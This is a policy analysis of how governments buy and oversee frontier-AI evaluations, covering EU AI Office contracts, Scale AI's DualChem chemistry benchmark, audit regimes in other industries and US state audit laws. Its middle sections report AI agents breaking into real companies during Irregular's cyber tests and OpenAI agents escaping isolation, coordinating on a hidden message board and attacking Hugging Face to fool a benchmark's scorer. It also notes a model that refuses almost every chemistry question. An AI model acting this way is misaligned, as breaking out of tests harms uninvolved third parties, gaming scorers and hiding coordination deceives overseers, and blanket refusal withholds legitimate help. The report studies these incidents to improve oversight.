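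The theory also gives a reason to buy. Suppose that effort *i* leads to an improvement worth *β(i)*. The ideal amount of effort is where *β′(i) = 1*. A private supplier that thinks of an improvement can bargain over the price and get half of the improvement's value, so the supplier stops where *½β′(i) = 1*. This is less than the ideal effort, but an employee whom the government could easily replace gets less than half the value and stops even sooner. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny concluded that governments should keep a service in-house when hidden cost-cutting would do serious damage and new ideas matter little. Contracting works better when new ideas matter a lot, or when competition or a good contract can protect quality.

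Tests of frontier models are hard to buy by tender because they require new ideas and because their quality is hard for the buyer to see. The Office can specify the number of questions, the delivery date and the report format, but it is much harder to specify that the questions should cover the steps where real weapons programmes fail, or that engineers should try as hard as a determined attacker would.

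Suppose a contractor can save €50,000 by having graduate students write the questions instead of experienced virologists, and the resulting mistakes make the test worth €120,000 less to the Office. The test still has the right number of questions and arrives on time, but the EU as a whole is €70,000 worse off, even after counting the contractor's saving.

Skimping on elicitation may be even harder to notice, because it usually makes the model look safer, and the provider has no reason to complain about that. A buyer that relies only on complaints would therefore tend to miss the mistakes that matter most for safety.

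How strongly this applies depends on the supplier. FAR.AI has no shareholders to pay, and many of its staff presumably chose the work because they care about AI safety. Technopolis and SecureBio have worked for governments before and would probably like to do so again, so they have reason to protect their reputations. But a nonprofit with a fixed budget also has to economize, and careful work improves a supplier's reputation only if customers can tell that it was careful.

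Civil servants can do poor work too, as when the UK institute used faulty instructions in its July 2026 test. But its staff had no profit to gain from the mistake, and the institute already held the full records, whereas a buyer has to secure such records in the contract.

### A three-year contract and a 14-month benchmark

A test can also lose its value as models improve. In July 2025, while the Office's tender was open, the research organization Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. The best score at launch was about 5%, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, a September 2026 article by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. That month GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best models.

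The first score comes from a set of 50 problems, and the second from the corrected version of June 2026, which had 43. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI reported that its update fixed errors in 42% of the problems across all tiers. But the corrections cannot explain most of the rise. Even if Tier 4 had the same share of flawed problems and the best model of July 2025 had solved all of them correctly, that model would have scored at most about 47%.

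Astra's result came about eight months into the Office's contracts, with more than two years left, so a test that contractors designed in early 2026 could be too easy for new models well before the contracts end. The errors are also a warning to buyers, because specialists wrote those problems and many mistakes still went uncorrected until almost a year after the launch.

Dangerous abilities may not improve as fast as mathematical ability, and a saturated safety test still has some use. If every new model passes a hard test of weapons knowledge, the Office learns that these models have crossed a threshold, but it can no longer use the test to tell whether the next model is more dangerous than the last. Red teaming and uplift studies stay useful longer because people can adapt them to each model.

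The length of the contracts may be reasonable, because the Office can order complex evaluations as it needs them and receives regular briefings on new models. Those provisions will help only if it keeps enough money for later work. If the Office spent most of a lot's budget on one large set of questions in the first year, it could end up with an outdated test and little money to replace it.

### The case for buying

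Buying evaluations was faster than hiring staff. The contractors started work about five months after bids closed, whereas the Office expects its next large group of enforcement staff to arrive during 2027. The new US laboratory that the Federation of American Scientists proposes would take about 18 months to set up.

Contracts can also bring in people the Office cannot employ. It can hire only EU citizens, but Technopolis's team includes academics from Oxford, and SecureBio is an American nonprofit. According to SamuelK, organizations from countries that could not bid may still have been able to subcontract. This is less certain because he relied partly on an AI-generated summary of the tender.

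Contracting suits rare skills because specialists can work part-time for several customers. The Office may need an expert on radiological weapons for a few weeks a year, and would struggle to offer them a satisfying full-time job. A contractor can share the same expert between a government, a foundation and a research project, provided none of them creates a conflict of interest.

Dividing the tender into lots spreads the risk. If one contractor does poor work on cyber-attacks, the work on manipulation can continue. FAR.AI works on two lots, though, so they are not fully separate. Each lot also appears to have a single winning team, so the Office cannot easily compare two suppliers' results on the same danger. A small second contract to repeat a few tests in each lot would help check the results.

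A tender with a known budget is also easier for outsiders to examine than a research partnership such as Scale AI's, whose price is not public. But the paperwork can deter good testers. SamuelK complained that AI tenders usually went to the same consultancies, which knew the procedures but had little expertise in AI. He advised organizations with fewer than 15 people to bid with a partner. His company sells help with bids, so he had a reason to make the process sound difficult. The two known winners only partly fit his complaint, since one is an established consultancy but the other is a group of specialists in AI safety and biological threats.

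### What the Office needs to know to judge the work

The Office needs engineers who can run the contractors' tests themselves, though it does not need its own expert on every weapon. The engineers could spend a week trying to raise the score of a model that a contractor has already tested, using better prompts and tools. A large improvement would suggest that the contractor had not tried hard enough. The engineers should also inspect the test environment before an agent uses it, because suppliers make mistakes there too, as test failures at the security company Irregular have shown.

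Checking the questions requires subject experts, but not many hours of their time. If one question in ten is wrong, an independent expert who examines 30 at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one mistake. Members of the scientific panel with no ties to the contractor could do this. The Office could also pay part of each fee only after such a check, which would give contractors a financial reason to care about errors that the contract does not describe.

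Officials who set thresholds need to understand how an attack would unfold, so they can ask why a score of 60% should worry them more than one of 50%. They also need access to national intelligence, because the Commission has no intelligence agency and member states hold most of the relevant classified information.

The timing of the new posts could make this harder. Staff who join in 2027 will arrive after the contractors have made many of their basic design choices, and some could leave after a year. The contracts with FAR.AI and Technopolis run until about the end of 2028. By then the Office will need the questions, the code and the full records of past runs, along with several people who have used them. Otherwise it will have to hire the same suppliers again to keep its tests working.

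## Scale AI and Irregular: companies that build and run tests

The EU AI Office's suppliers have not had time to show what they can do, but Scale AI and Irregular have. Scale AI, a San Francisco company that mainly sells training data to AI developers, built a chemistry test with CAISI, the US testing center. Irregular, a security company with offices in Israel and the United States, runs cyber tests for developers. During Irregular's tests in 2026, models from at least three developers broke into real organizations' systems.

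### How Scale and CAISI made DualChem

Scale announced the partnership in February 2025, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. The partnership is a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), which does not let the institute contribute money, so Scale presumably covered most of its own costs. In return, Scale became the first outside company authorized to assess models for the institute, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. That status is valuable to a company that wants to sell testing to developers and other governments.

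Under the original plan, Scale and the institute would develop testing methods together, and developers of any size could then have Scale test their models in subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and coding. Scale argued that this would spare governments the cost of building their own testing infrastructure. But each developer could choose whether to share its results with the institute, so the government might never have learned of the most worrying ones.

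DualChem, the first benchmark from the agreement, is closer to what a government needs. Scale released it on 28 October 2026, more than 20 months after the announcement, and had already run it on roughly 30 frontier models. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said Scale asked the government which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

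The 20 months are a poor guide to how long such a test takes to write, because the institute also changed its name and lost two directors in that time. Fenkell said Scale could "easily" build more tests like it in any field the government cares about, but no second test has yet appeared to support this sales claim.

Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes how the company divides the work with CAISI. Scale builds and runs the benchmarks, while the government supplies subject expertise and interprets the results. The government therefore keeps the decisions about what to test and what to do about the results. For DualChem, experts put together 600 questions, and evaluators with PhD-level training reviewed them. Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, worked alongside CAISI.

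The partnership also let some of this work reach the public. Scale was free to announce DualChem in October even though CAISI was still under orders not to publish its own assessments. But the public heard about a government test from company executives, who naturally presented it as a success.

### What the scores show

Earlier chemistry benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests, which a model can often detect from the wording alone. DualChem's questions are realistic and ambiguous, so a correct answer could help a legitimate chemist or someone with bad intentions.

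Models generally answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. With 600 questions, each score has a margin of error of about plus or minus four percentage points at 95% confidence. The gap between the best models and the typical one is much too large to be chance, but a ranking of models two or three points apart would be unreliable. Mistakes in the questions or the marking scheme would add to this uncertainty.

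It is hard to know whether 67% is alarming without a comparison, such as the score of a trained chemist or a beginner with a search engine. The figures also depend on how Scale counted refusals. If a refusal counts as a wrong answer, a "helpful-only" version of the same model would score higher.

Sehwag said her team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get from a model. Accuracy scores alone can't show this, as the biology trial by Hong and colleagues showed. DualChem measures whether a model gives correct information, which uplift requires, but a government would need a study with people to find out how much they could do with that information.

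Models' assessments of how seriously a question could be misused often differed from experts' assessments. Even when a model identified a harmful use for a question, it usually still answered. Sehwag had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but her team found no such relationship.

Answering an ambiguous question is not in itself a failure, since most people who ask one are probably students or working chemists. The missing relationship between risk and refusal is more worrying, because it suggests that the models refuse based on something other than risk, and that making them refuse more often would mostly inconvenience honest users. This conclusion relies on the experts' ratings, though, and experts may well disagree about ambiguous questions.

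An average over 30 models can also hide opposite problems. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026), a separate chemistry benchmark, found that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 refused almost everything, including harmless questions, while DeepSeek V4 Flash refused almost nothing. Neither model's refusals would separate risky questions from harmless ones very well, but Meta would need to loosen its safeguards and DeepSeek to tighten them. An official deciding which developer to contact would need DualChem's results for each model.

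DualChem should stay useful for a while, because even the best models got about a third of the questions wrong, but that may not last long. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), found that many biology tasks no longer gave useful information about new models, although a set of harder tasks still did. CAISI could keep DualChem useful for longer by replacing the questions that nearly every model now answers correctly.

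### Who holds the questions, and whom Scale works for

Fenkell said it was important that the questions were new to the models and that the data stayed private, because models "overfit" to tests that circulate widely. Scale needed the questions to run the test, and CAISI, as a partner in the work, presumably has them too. The questions are less secure than this suggests, because running DualChem on 30 models could have exposed them to a dozen or so developers.

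Private questions are also hard for outsiders to check. CAISI can examine them, but it helped make the test, so its review would not be independent. Chemists from the Energy Department's laboratories, who already take part in CAISI's TRAINS Taskforce, could review a random sample without making it public. They could also rate the risk of each question without seeing the first experts' ratings, which would show how much the refusal finding depends on the raters.

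Scale says it has worked with the leading AI developers since 2023, and its main business is training data. This creates an unusual conflict of interest. A company that knows what a secret chemistry test covers could sell a developer data that happens to make the developer's model score higher, even if nobody copies a question. Such a company also has a commercial reason not to embarrass a customer.

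The conflict of interest is greatest with Meta. In June 2025, four months after Scale's partnership with the institute began, Meta took a large minority stake in Scale and hired its founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang. If Scale tests a Meta model, it is now scoring a part-owner's product, and a low score for a rival's model could also help Meta.

There is no public sign that Scale has favoured anyone. DualChem's main findings are unflattering to AI developers in general, but they are industry-wide averages and don't reflect badly on any one company. CAISI could reduce the risk of favouritism by rerunning the test itself on a few models, including one of Meta's, and by requiring Scale to keep staff who know the questions away from its data business. Rerunning a finished test costs much less than writing one, so even CAISI's small budget should cover it.

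Scale's proposals would give companies like it a much larger role. In its May essay, the company complained that the US government relies too heavily on developers to assess and disclose their models' risks, and called third-party evaluators the "backbone" of a better system. The complaint is fair, but Scale is a supplier to those developers, so replacing their tests with Scale's would remove only part of the dependence. Scale also works with governments. The Defense Department hired it in 2024 to work out how to test large language models, and Scale AI (2025) announced an agreement with South Korea's AI Safety Institute.

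### The breaches during Irregular's tests

Irregular runs simulated cyber-attacks with unreleased models. Before a release, it typically runs thousands of simulations on the new model and at least one older model for comparison, and it usually has 48 to 72 hours to finish, according to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*.

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its Claude models during tests in Irregular's environments. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company says it looked through its old test runs only because OpenAI had just disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

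| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | The earliest of Anthropic's three incidents |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models had attacked Hugging Face from a different test environment |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts its review and stops all its cyber tests |
| 24 July | Anthropic has identified all three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and contacts the affected organizations |
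| 30 July | Anthropic tells the public |
| 5 August | Meta confirms that one of its models also broke into a company |
| 7 August | Semafor reports that OpenAI, too, had a breach during testing with Irregular |

The first breach went unnoticed for about three months. Neither Irregular nor Anthropic was watching the runs closely enough to see it, and the first two victims Anthropic contacted had not noticed it either. The most serious incident exposed passwords, other credentials and a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, the model's actions affected 15 real systems, including one that a security company had not known it had.

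The three models reacted differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 carried on. Mythos 5 suspected that its targets were real but persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. An unreleased research model broke into a company's application, concluded that the company was real, and stopped. The New York Times' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* described this last case as a decision not to attack, which is too generous because the model had already broken in. Anthropic sees a hopeful pattern in the order of the three models but warns that three uncontrolled cases can't establish one.

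Meta's case became public through a leak. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into a company and changed its internal systems. Fortune (2026) dates that report to a Thursday, which is probably a day late, because CTV News says Meta confirmed the breach on Wednesday, 5 August. Meta had commissioned the test, and its spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", according to a CNN report that Willison (2026) quoted in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Meta promised to publish more once it had established the facts, according to Ticong (2026) in *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*.

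Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic each broke into an outside organization during Irregular's tests. CyberScoop identifies the OpenAI model as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's breach with Irregular is separate from the attack on Hugging Face, which came out of a test OpenAI ran itself.

### Who was responsible for the set-up

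Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines Irregular provided did have access. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the companies and says either could have caught it by checking the connections beforehand or reading the logs. It decided to approach the repairs as if it were entirely at fault.

In a short statement, Meta blamed the error on Irregular alone. Anthropic's account is more convincing because it is much more detailed and Anthropic had nothing to gain by sharing the blame. It also fits Irregular's plan for a clearer process to agree each test's set-up and assumptions with its customers, which would be unnecessary if Irregular had simply failed to follow their instructions.

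Irregular says that every later disclosure concerned the same problem its customer revealed on 30 July, and that the problem came from a single scenario. Its engineers had given a fictional company in that scenario a name that turned out to match a real website. This probably explains why several developers' models attacked the same kind of target. It does not explain every incident, because Anthropic's three came from three different scenarios. The open internet connection was the more general failure, and the matching name was one of the ways it led to harm.

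The total number of breaches is still uncertain. The Record noted that Irregular's account did not give a figure. Anthropic later scanned many more transcripts and reported a total of four incidents, all in tests built by the same partner.

Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run. Testers run many simulations, though, and at a rate of exactly one in 10,000, a set of 5,000 would have about a 39% chance of producing at least one incident. Automatic alarms are little help because a model carrying out its assigned task in a cyber test already looks like an intruder. The monitor has to detect when the target has changed, and few existing tools can.

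### What carries over to a government buyer

Private developers commissioned these tests, so they are not direct evidence about government contracts. But the technical danger would be the same whether a ministry hired a contractor or ran the test itself, as the UK institute did with its live-internet test.

A government might be slower to notice a breach. Anthropic found its incidents because it had kept transcripts of its own model's runs. A developer that has agreed not to log a government's tests has no transcripts to search, so the contractor would hold the only full record. A government that asks for such an agreement should get the contractor's logs as the test runs and have its own staff read them.

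A ministry's contract should also settle in advance who must be told about a breach and how quickly. Irregular waited to publish its account until its customers had published theirs, which it described as respect for their processes. This is normal between a company and its clients, but a ministry can't wait for a supplier's other customers to make their statements if the same fault might be affecting its own tests. The contract can require notice within a day, but it can't list every mistake that might lead to a breach, for the reasons Hart, Shleifer and Vishny gave, so the ministry also needs to inspect the environment itself.

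Government tests are under less time pressure than developers' tests. Developers set a schedule of two or three days because they wanted to release a product. The US executive order allows up to 30 days of government access, which is enough time to check every connection before the first run and to stop if something looks wrong.

Three competing developers hired Irregular, and all three had the same kind of accident. If a government hired Irregular for a second opinion on one of these developers' cyber tests, the same people might repeat their mistakes, perhaps on the same simulated network. The government would learn more from a tester with a separate environment, even if that tester had less experience.

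### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

In its work on the Hugging Face attack, METR investigated a test that had gone wrong rather than building or running one. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack.

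OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cyber benchmark, and meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

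Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could solve. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its targets are impossible to break into in the intended way. Wijk and colleagues found that the impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat, and the search led them to the message board. In two of Anthropic's incidents, Claude similarly looked for targets on the internet after failing to reach the simulated one. A flawed task can set off dangerous behaviour in a capable agent as well as distort its score, so checking that every task has a solution is also a safety measure.

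The investigators' access was good by the standards of the field. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, themselves or with software, including the agents' private reasoning, and questioned nine OpenAI researchers. At first OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Because that selection favoured agents that joined in, it could not have shown what share of all the agents did so. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts of agents that had used the message board.

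METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. The investigators needed the models because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), far more than three people could read. If a government agency paid the same price for a similar investigation, the computing alone would cost the equivalent of 4% of CAISI's annual funding.

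The investigators gave most of the transcript reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents they were investigating. It made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had. Another developer's model could have repeated part of the analysis if OpenAI had been willing to allow that use of the transcripts.

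OpenAI also decided what the investigation covered. It included events only up to 13 July, although the agents went on to compromise OpenAI's own infrastructure in the following days. It excluded how OpenAI had handled the incident and what it planned to change. The investigators could therefore establish what the agents did, but could not judge whether the company should have stopped them sooner or whether its planned changes would work. A government would want to know both before allowing similar tests.

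OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the basic terms of the investigation, and it limited how much of the agents' reasoning the investigators could quote. The investigators said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report mentions it. They also admitted worrying that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and said this had influenced some decisions about wording and redactions, but not their substantive claims.

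METR's need for future invitations is therefore a conflict of interest even without a fee. Its report still contains plenty that OpenAI would have preferred not to see published, and it disclosed the weaknesses of its methods more openly than Irregular did. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* came out the same day and mentions a separate review by the security company CrowdStrike. Forlini (2026) found in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that, even with all three accounts, OpenAI had left some matters undisclosed.

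METR has since asked for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and examine their training data (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). Anthropic has discussed giving METR all the transcripts from its own incidents and some access to the models, but at the end of August that review was still only planned (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)).

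The UK institute wants METR to review its July test as well. One nonprofit could end up examining the accidents of two leading developers and of the government body that tests their models. METR's experience makes it the obvious choice each time, but it would be awkward for METR to criticize the institute and then need its cooperation soon afterward. A government could pay for a second team of investigators and decide which questions they ask.

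## How nine other industries divide testing between public and private bodies

Stein and colleagues compared nine regimes for checking such things as aircraft, medical devices and company accounts, to see when public bodies do the checking and when they leave it to private firms. Eight of the regimes are American, and the ninth is the European Union's system of audits for large online platforms.

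### When public bodies do the checking

The researchers rated each industry high (3), medium (2) or low (1) on seven factors. Four describe the risk: how much harm outsiders could suffer, how uncertain the danger is, how costly it is to check a company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. The other three are market concentration, the rarity of the auditors' skills and public attention. They then ranked the industries by how much public bodies take part in developing audits, collecting evidence and judging it.

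The table's first column of scores averages the study's ratings for the four risk factors only. The second column is the study's own average across all the factors.

| Regime | Four risk factors | All factors | Rank for public involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber security of nuclear plants | 2.50 | 2.66 | 1 |
| Aircraft safety | 2.50 | 2.43 | 2 |
| Medical software | 2.25 | 2.29 | 3 |
| Large online platforms (EU) | 1.75 | 2.00 | 4 |
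| Cyber security of defence contractors | 1.75 | 1.86 | 5 |
| Cyber security of power grids | 2.00 | 1.86 | 6 |
| Radio devices | 1.75 | 1.43 | 7–9 |
| Company accounts | 1.50 | 1.43 | 7–9 |
| Credit ratings of securities | 1.50 | 1.50 | 7–9 |

Public bodies do the most testing work in the industries with the highest scores. At a nuclear plant, a government inspector helps collect the evidence and judges it. For a radio device, a private laboratory collects and judges the evidence, and the government checks only the laboratory.

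The pattern is clear at the top of the table but weaker in the middle. On the four risk factors alone, power grids score higher than online platforms, yet public bodies do less of the testing for grids. Radio devices score the same as platforms, even though private firms do nearly all the testing for radio devices. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there are only nine cases and the people who proposed the theory scored them all.

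Some of the measures are also loose. The researchers measured public attention by the number of Google News results, and they measured concentration in aviation using figures for airlines, although manufacturers, not airlines, submit new aircraft for approval.

### The three-step rule and its main limit

Stein and colleagues turned this pattern into a rule for governments. A government should first use the four risk factors to judge how critical an audit is. If it is critical, a public body should do the audit or appoint a private firm to do it. A company should choose its own auditor only when the risks are well understood and the tests are standardized.

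The second step is to ask who has the staff, skills and access to do the work, or could build them. Public bodies grow slowly, so they struggle when there are thousands of products to check. Frontier AI has few developers and very expensive models, so there are few enough audits for a government team to do many of them. The third step is to match the audit to a type of auditor: a public body, a publicly appointed firm, a firm the company selects, or the company's own staff.

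The study describes who does the checking in each industry but, as the researchers acknowledge, does not measure whether the checking works. They assume that a regime works well when the auditors suit the risks, but an industry's regime could be the result of lobbying or historical accident.

The study rates the potential harm from bad credit ratings as low because its example of what could go wrong is a technical failure at a large retail bank. Its rule would therefore have left credit rating to private firms, as the United States did before 2008. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and could go to another agency if the first did not give them the top rating. Agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky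 mortgages, and investors relied on those ratings until the housing market collapsed. A government that underestimates the harm at the first step could make the same mistake with AI.

### Where "hundreds of staff" comes from

The researchers used a simple scaling by revenue to estimate that a large jurisdiction would need hundreds of auditors. They estimated how many staff each US regulator uses for audits, divided that number by the regulated industry's US revenue, and multiplied the result by $25 billion, the revenue of the US generative AI industry in 2024.

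| Regime | Audit staff | US revenue | Staff per $1 billion | Scaled to $25 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cyber security | 36 | $0.36 billion | 100 | 2,500 |
| Aircraft safety | 1,822 | $63 billion | 28.9 | 723 |
| Power-grid cyber security | 11 | $0.81 billion | 13.6 | 340 |
| Medical devices | 1,207 | $184.6 billion | 6.5 | 163 |

The nuclear row differs from the published one because Stein and colleagues report 66.67 staff per $1 billion, but their own staff and revenue figures give 100. The published ratio would scale to about 1,670 staff. With either ratio, the estimates based on the three most critical regimes are at least ten times apart, so "hundreds" is a rough midpoint.

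The staff counts are also guesses, because regulators do not report how many people work on audits. For aviation, the researchers counted the employees in two divisions and assumed that each division's staff split their time evenly among its listed tasks. Three-quarters of the 1,822 staff come from the Flight Standards division, which mainly oversees airlines, pilots and mechanics. Counting only the 452 from the division that certifies aircraft would give about 180 staff for AI instead of 723.

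The researchers concede that revenue is a poor guide to the amount of testing. If the AI industry's revenue grew to $100 billion, the aviation ratio would imply about 2,900 staff, even if companies released no more models than before.

The researchers also asked 11 specialists from AI companies, regulators, universities and nonprofits how many people it would take to test one model. The specialists estimated that in one to three years, if the risks proved serious, each of four demanding kinds of test would need 10 to 100 people for a month. The four were expert red teaming, eliciting dangerous abilities, studies of users, and studies of wider social effects. Together they would take 40 to 400 person-months per model, so a government that tested ten models a year would need about 33 to 330 full-time testers.

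This second method is more convincing because it starts from the work. The UK AI Security Institute, with more than 100 technical staff by 2025, falls within its range. But the range is very wide, and the specialists made their estimates in 2024, before AI agents could do as much of the routine testing as they can now.

### Aviation and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation ranks second for public involvement, but US law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate much of the checking to private individuals and companies. At a large manufacturer, the FAA authorizes a unit of the company's employees to review designs and approve test results. The company pays them, but in this role they represent the FAA. The agency decides which parts of a new aircraft it will examine itself. Boeing's unit had roughly 1,500 members, and the FAA office that supervised it had a few dozen.

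Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor.

An international panel of aviation regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work on it was adequate. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who represented the agency.

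The House transportation committee's final report, published in September 2020, describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and called the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

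The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected. Government employment therefore did not guarantee independence either.

These findings support the first step of the rule, that critical checks need an independent auditor. They also show a weakness in the ranking, which mostly reflects who has formal authority. A regulator can have that authority while the company's employees decide what information it receives. Of the 452 aircraft-certification staff in the staffing estimate, Stein and colleagues assigned half to overseeing manufacturers and the people and organizations that do delegated work.

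The FAA has delegated work for decades, and many safe aircraft have gone through the same system, so the crashes do not show that delegation always fails. FAA engineers working alone might also have missed the problem with MCAS. In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the members of these company units, and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with their work.

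For AI, the equivalent would be a developer's employee who tests a model on the government's behalf. This employee would know the model better than most officials could, but would need a way to report directly to the government and protection from their managers. The agency would also need enough engineers to recognize when a small software change needed closer review.

### Who should write which test

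The nine regimes mostly help with the question of who should run and judge tests. In a memo from January 2025, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, extend the approach to writing them. They compare four options:

- A government body writes the test itself. This protects secrets and keeps companies at a distance, but it is expensive and does little to develop outside expertise.
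- The government writes it jointly with contractors, as CAISI did with Scale AI for DualChem. It gains specialists and can still use classified information, but coordinating the work takes time and money.
- The government or a company gives grants to outsiders, who work independently. They can try unusual ideas and repeat each other's work, but the government has less control over quality.
- The AI company writes the test. It has the expertise and the model, as well as a reason to prefer an easy test.

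To choose among these, officials first work out who can write the test. The memo lists four criteria concerning the risk: the subject expertise needed, the secrecy of the information, the urgency, and how much the test's developer would want to prevent the harm. Four more concern the method: access to models, cost, technical skill, and how easily someone else could verify the finished test. Officials then choose the most suitable of the capable candidates, considering speed and independence. If the best candidate has a conflict of interest, they ask whether a public body would notice a bad test.

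Writing a classified test of whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon requires classified knowledge, which rules out ordinary university groups and most companies. The government's nuclear laboratories can write one, though they may need the developer's cooperation and cleared AI engineers from elsewhere.

That leaves the government and its contractors. A developer's own staff might work faster, but outsiders could not inspect the secret questions to check whether they were too easy. The government should therefore lead, with contractors helping where they have clearance, as in NNSA's early tests of Claude. Government and contractor staff are hard to tell apart in this case, because contractors employ the scientists at NNSA's laboratories.

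A public benchmark of general biology knowledge is nearly the opposite case. Thousands of university biologists could write the questions, none of the information is secret, and the same questions work on any model through its public interface. Other biologists can read the test and find mistakes. A grant to a university or nonprofit is therefore a sensible choice. Even an AI company could write a useful test of this kind, because outsiders could check it.

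Published questions can end up in models' training data, though. The question writers could keep a third of them private, and the government could pay a second team to review that third.

Tests between these extremes are harder to place. Thurnherr and colleagues assumed in a memo that developing a study of biological uplift would be relatively cheap because it needs no lengthy technical work, but the biology trial by Hong and colleagues was expensive. Much of the money presumably went on running the trial rather than designing it, but a government would have to budget for both to get a result. The trial gives more support to the memo's broader advice to fund outsiders for such studies, since a nonprofit ran it.

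The memo also does not weight its criteria. If a danger is urgent and the developer could write a test in two weeks, but an independent team would need six months, the memo does not settle whether speed or independence matters more. A reasonable compromise would be to use the developer's test until the independent one is ready.

Several of the memo's 15 authors worked for organizations that could benefit from its advice to fund and accredit outside testers, including Apollo Research and SecureBio. That is a reason to look carefully at its proposals to spend public money on building a market for outside testing, though it does not make the advice wrong. One of the better proposals, which would cost little, is for a government body to negotiate access to models on behalf of outside testers, so that the testers would not depend on developers for their next job.

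### Illinois requires audits, and California approves auditors

Since the summer of 2026, US lawmakers and AI companies have moved towards private auditors. In some older industries, such as aviation and medical devices, public bodies first spent years learning from their access to companies' information, according to Stein and colleagues. They then wrote more standardized guidelines, which let private auditors take over some of the work. AI has not reached that stage. Kalkar and colleagues observe that there are still no agreed criteria for certifying AI evaluators and no institutions to certify them.

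Illinois has gone furthest in requiring audits. Its SB 315, signed on 6 July, applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028 each must hire an outside auditor every year. New York and California probably don't require any audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says neither does, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois requirement unique, though Capitol News Illinois reported that New York already required a single audit.

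Under Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety. But no state body approves auditors in advance, and the audit provisions do not expressly bar an auditor from selling the developer other services.

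The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's safety requirements, above all whether it has followed its own published safety framework. The law does not require the auditor to test the model, so a developer could pass by carefully following a weak framework. The audit is still useful because a company that promises to test for weapons risks before each release would have to show an outsider that it did so. Under the three-step rule, private firms can do such governance audits, provided a public body oversees them.

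California will oversee private AI assessors but does not require companies to use them. SB 813 became law on 9 September, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). It gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending or removing them. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets these organizations charge the companies they assess market rates, as long as the amount does not depend on the findings. They must report every year on their methods and relevant changes in their funding.

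California does not require companies to hire AI auditors. The main incentive to hire one is that a court may treat an audit as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone sues over harm from an AI system. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Officials would then know who is working as an auditor, but registration alone would not prove competence.

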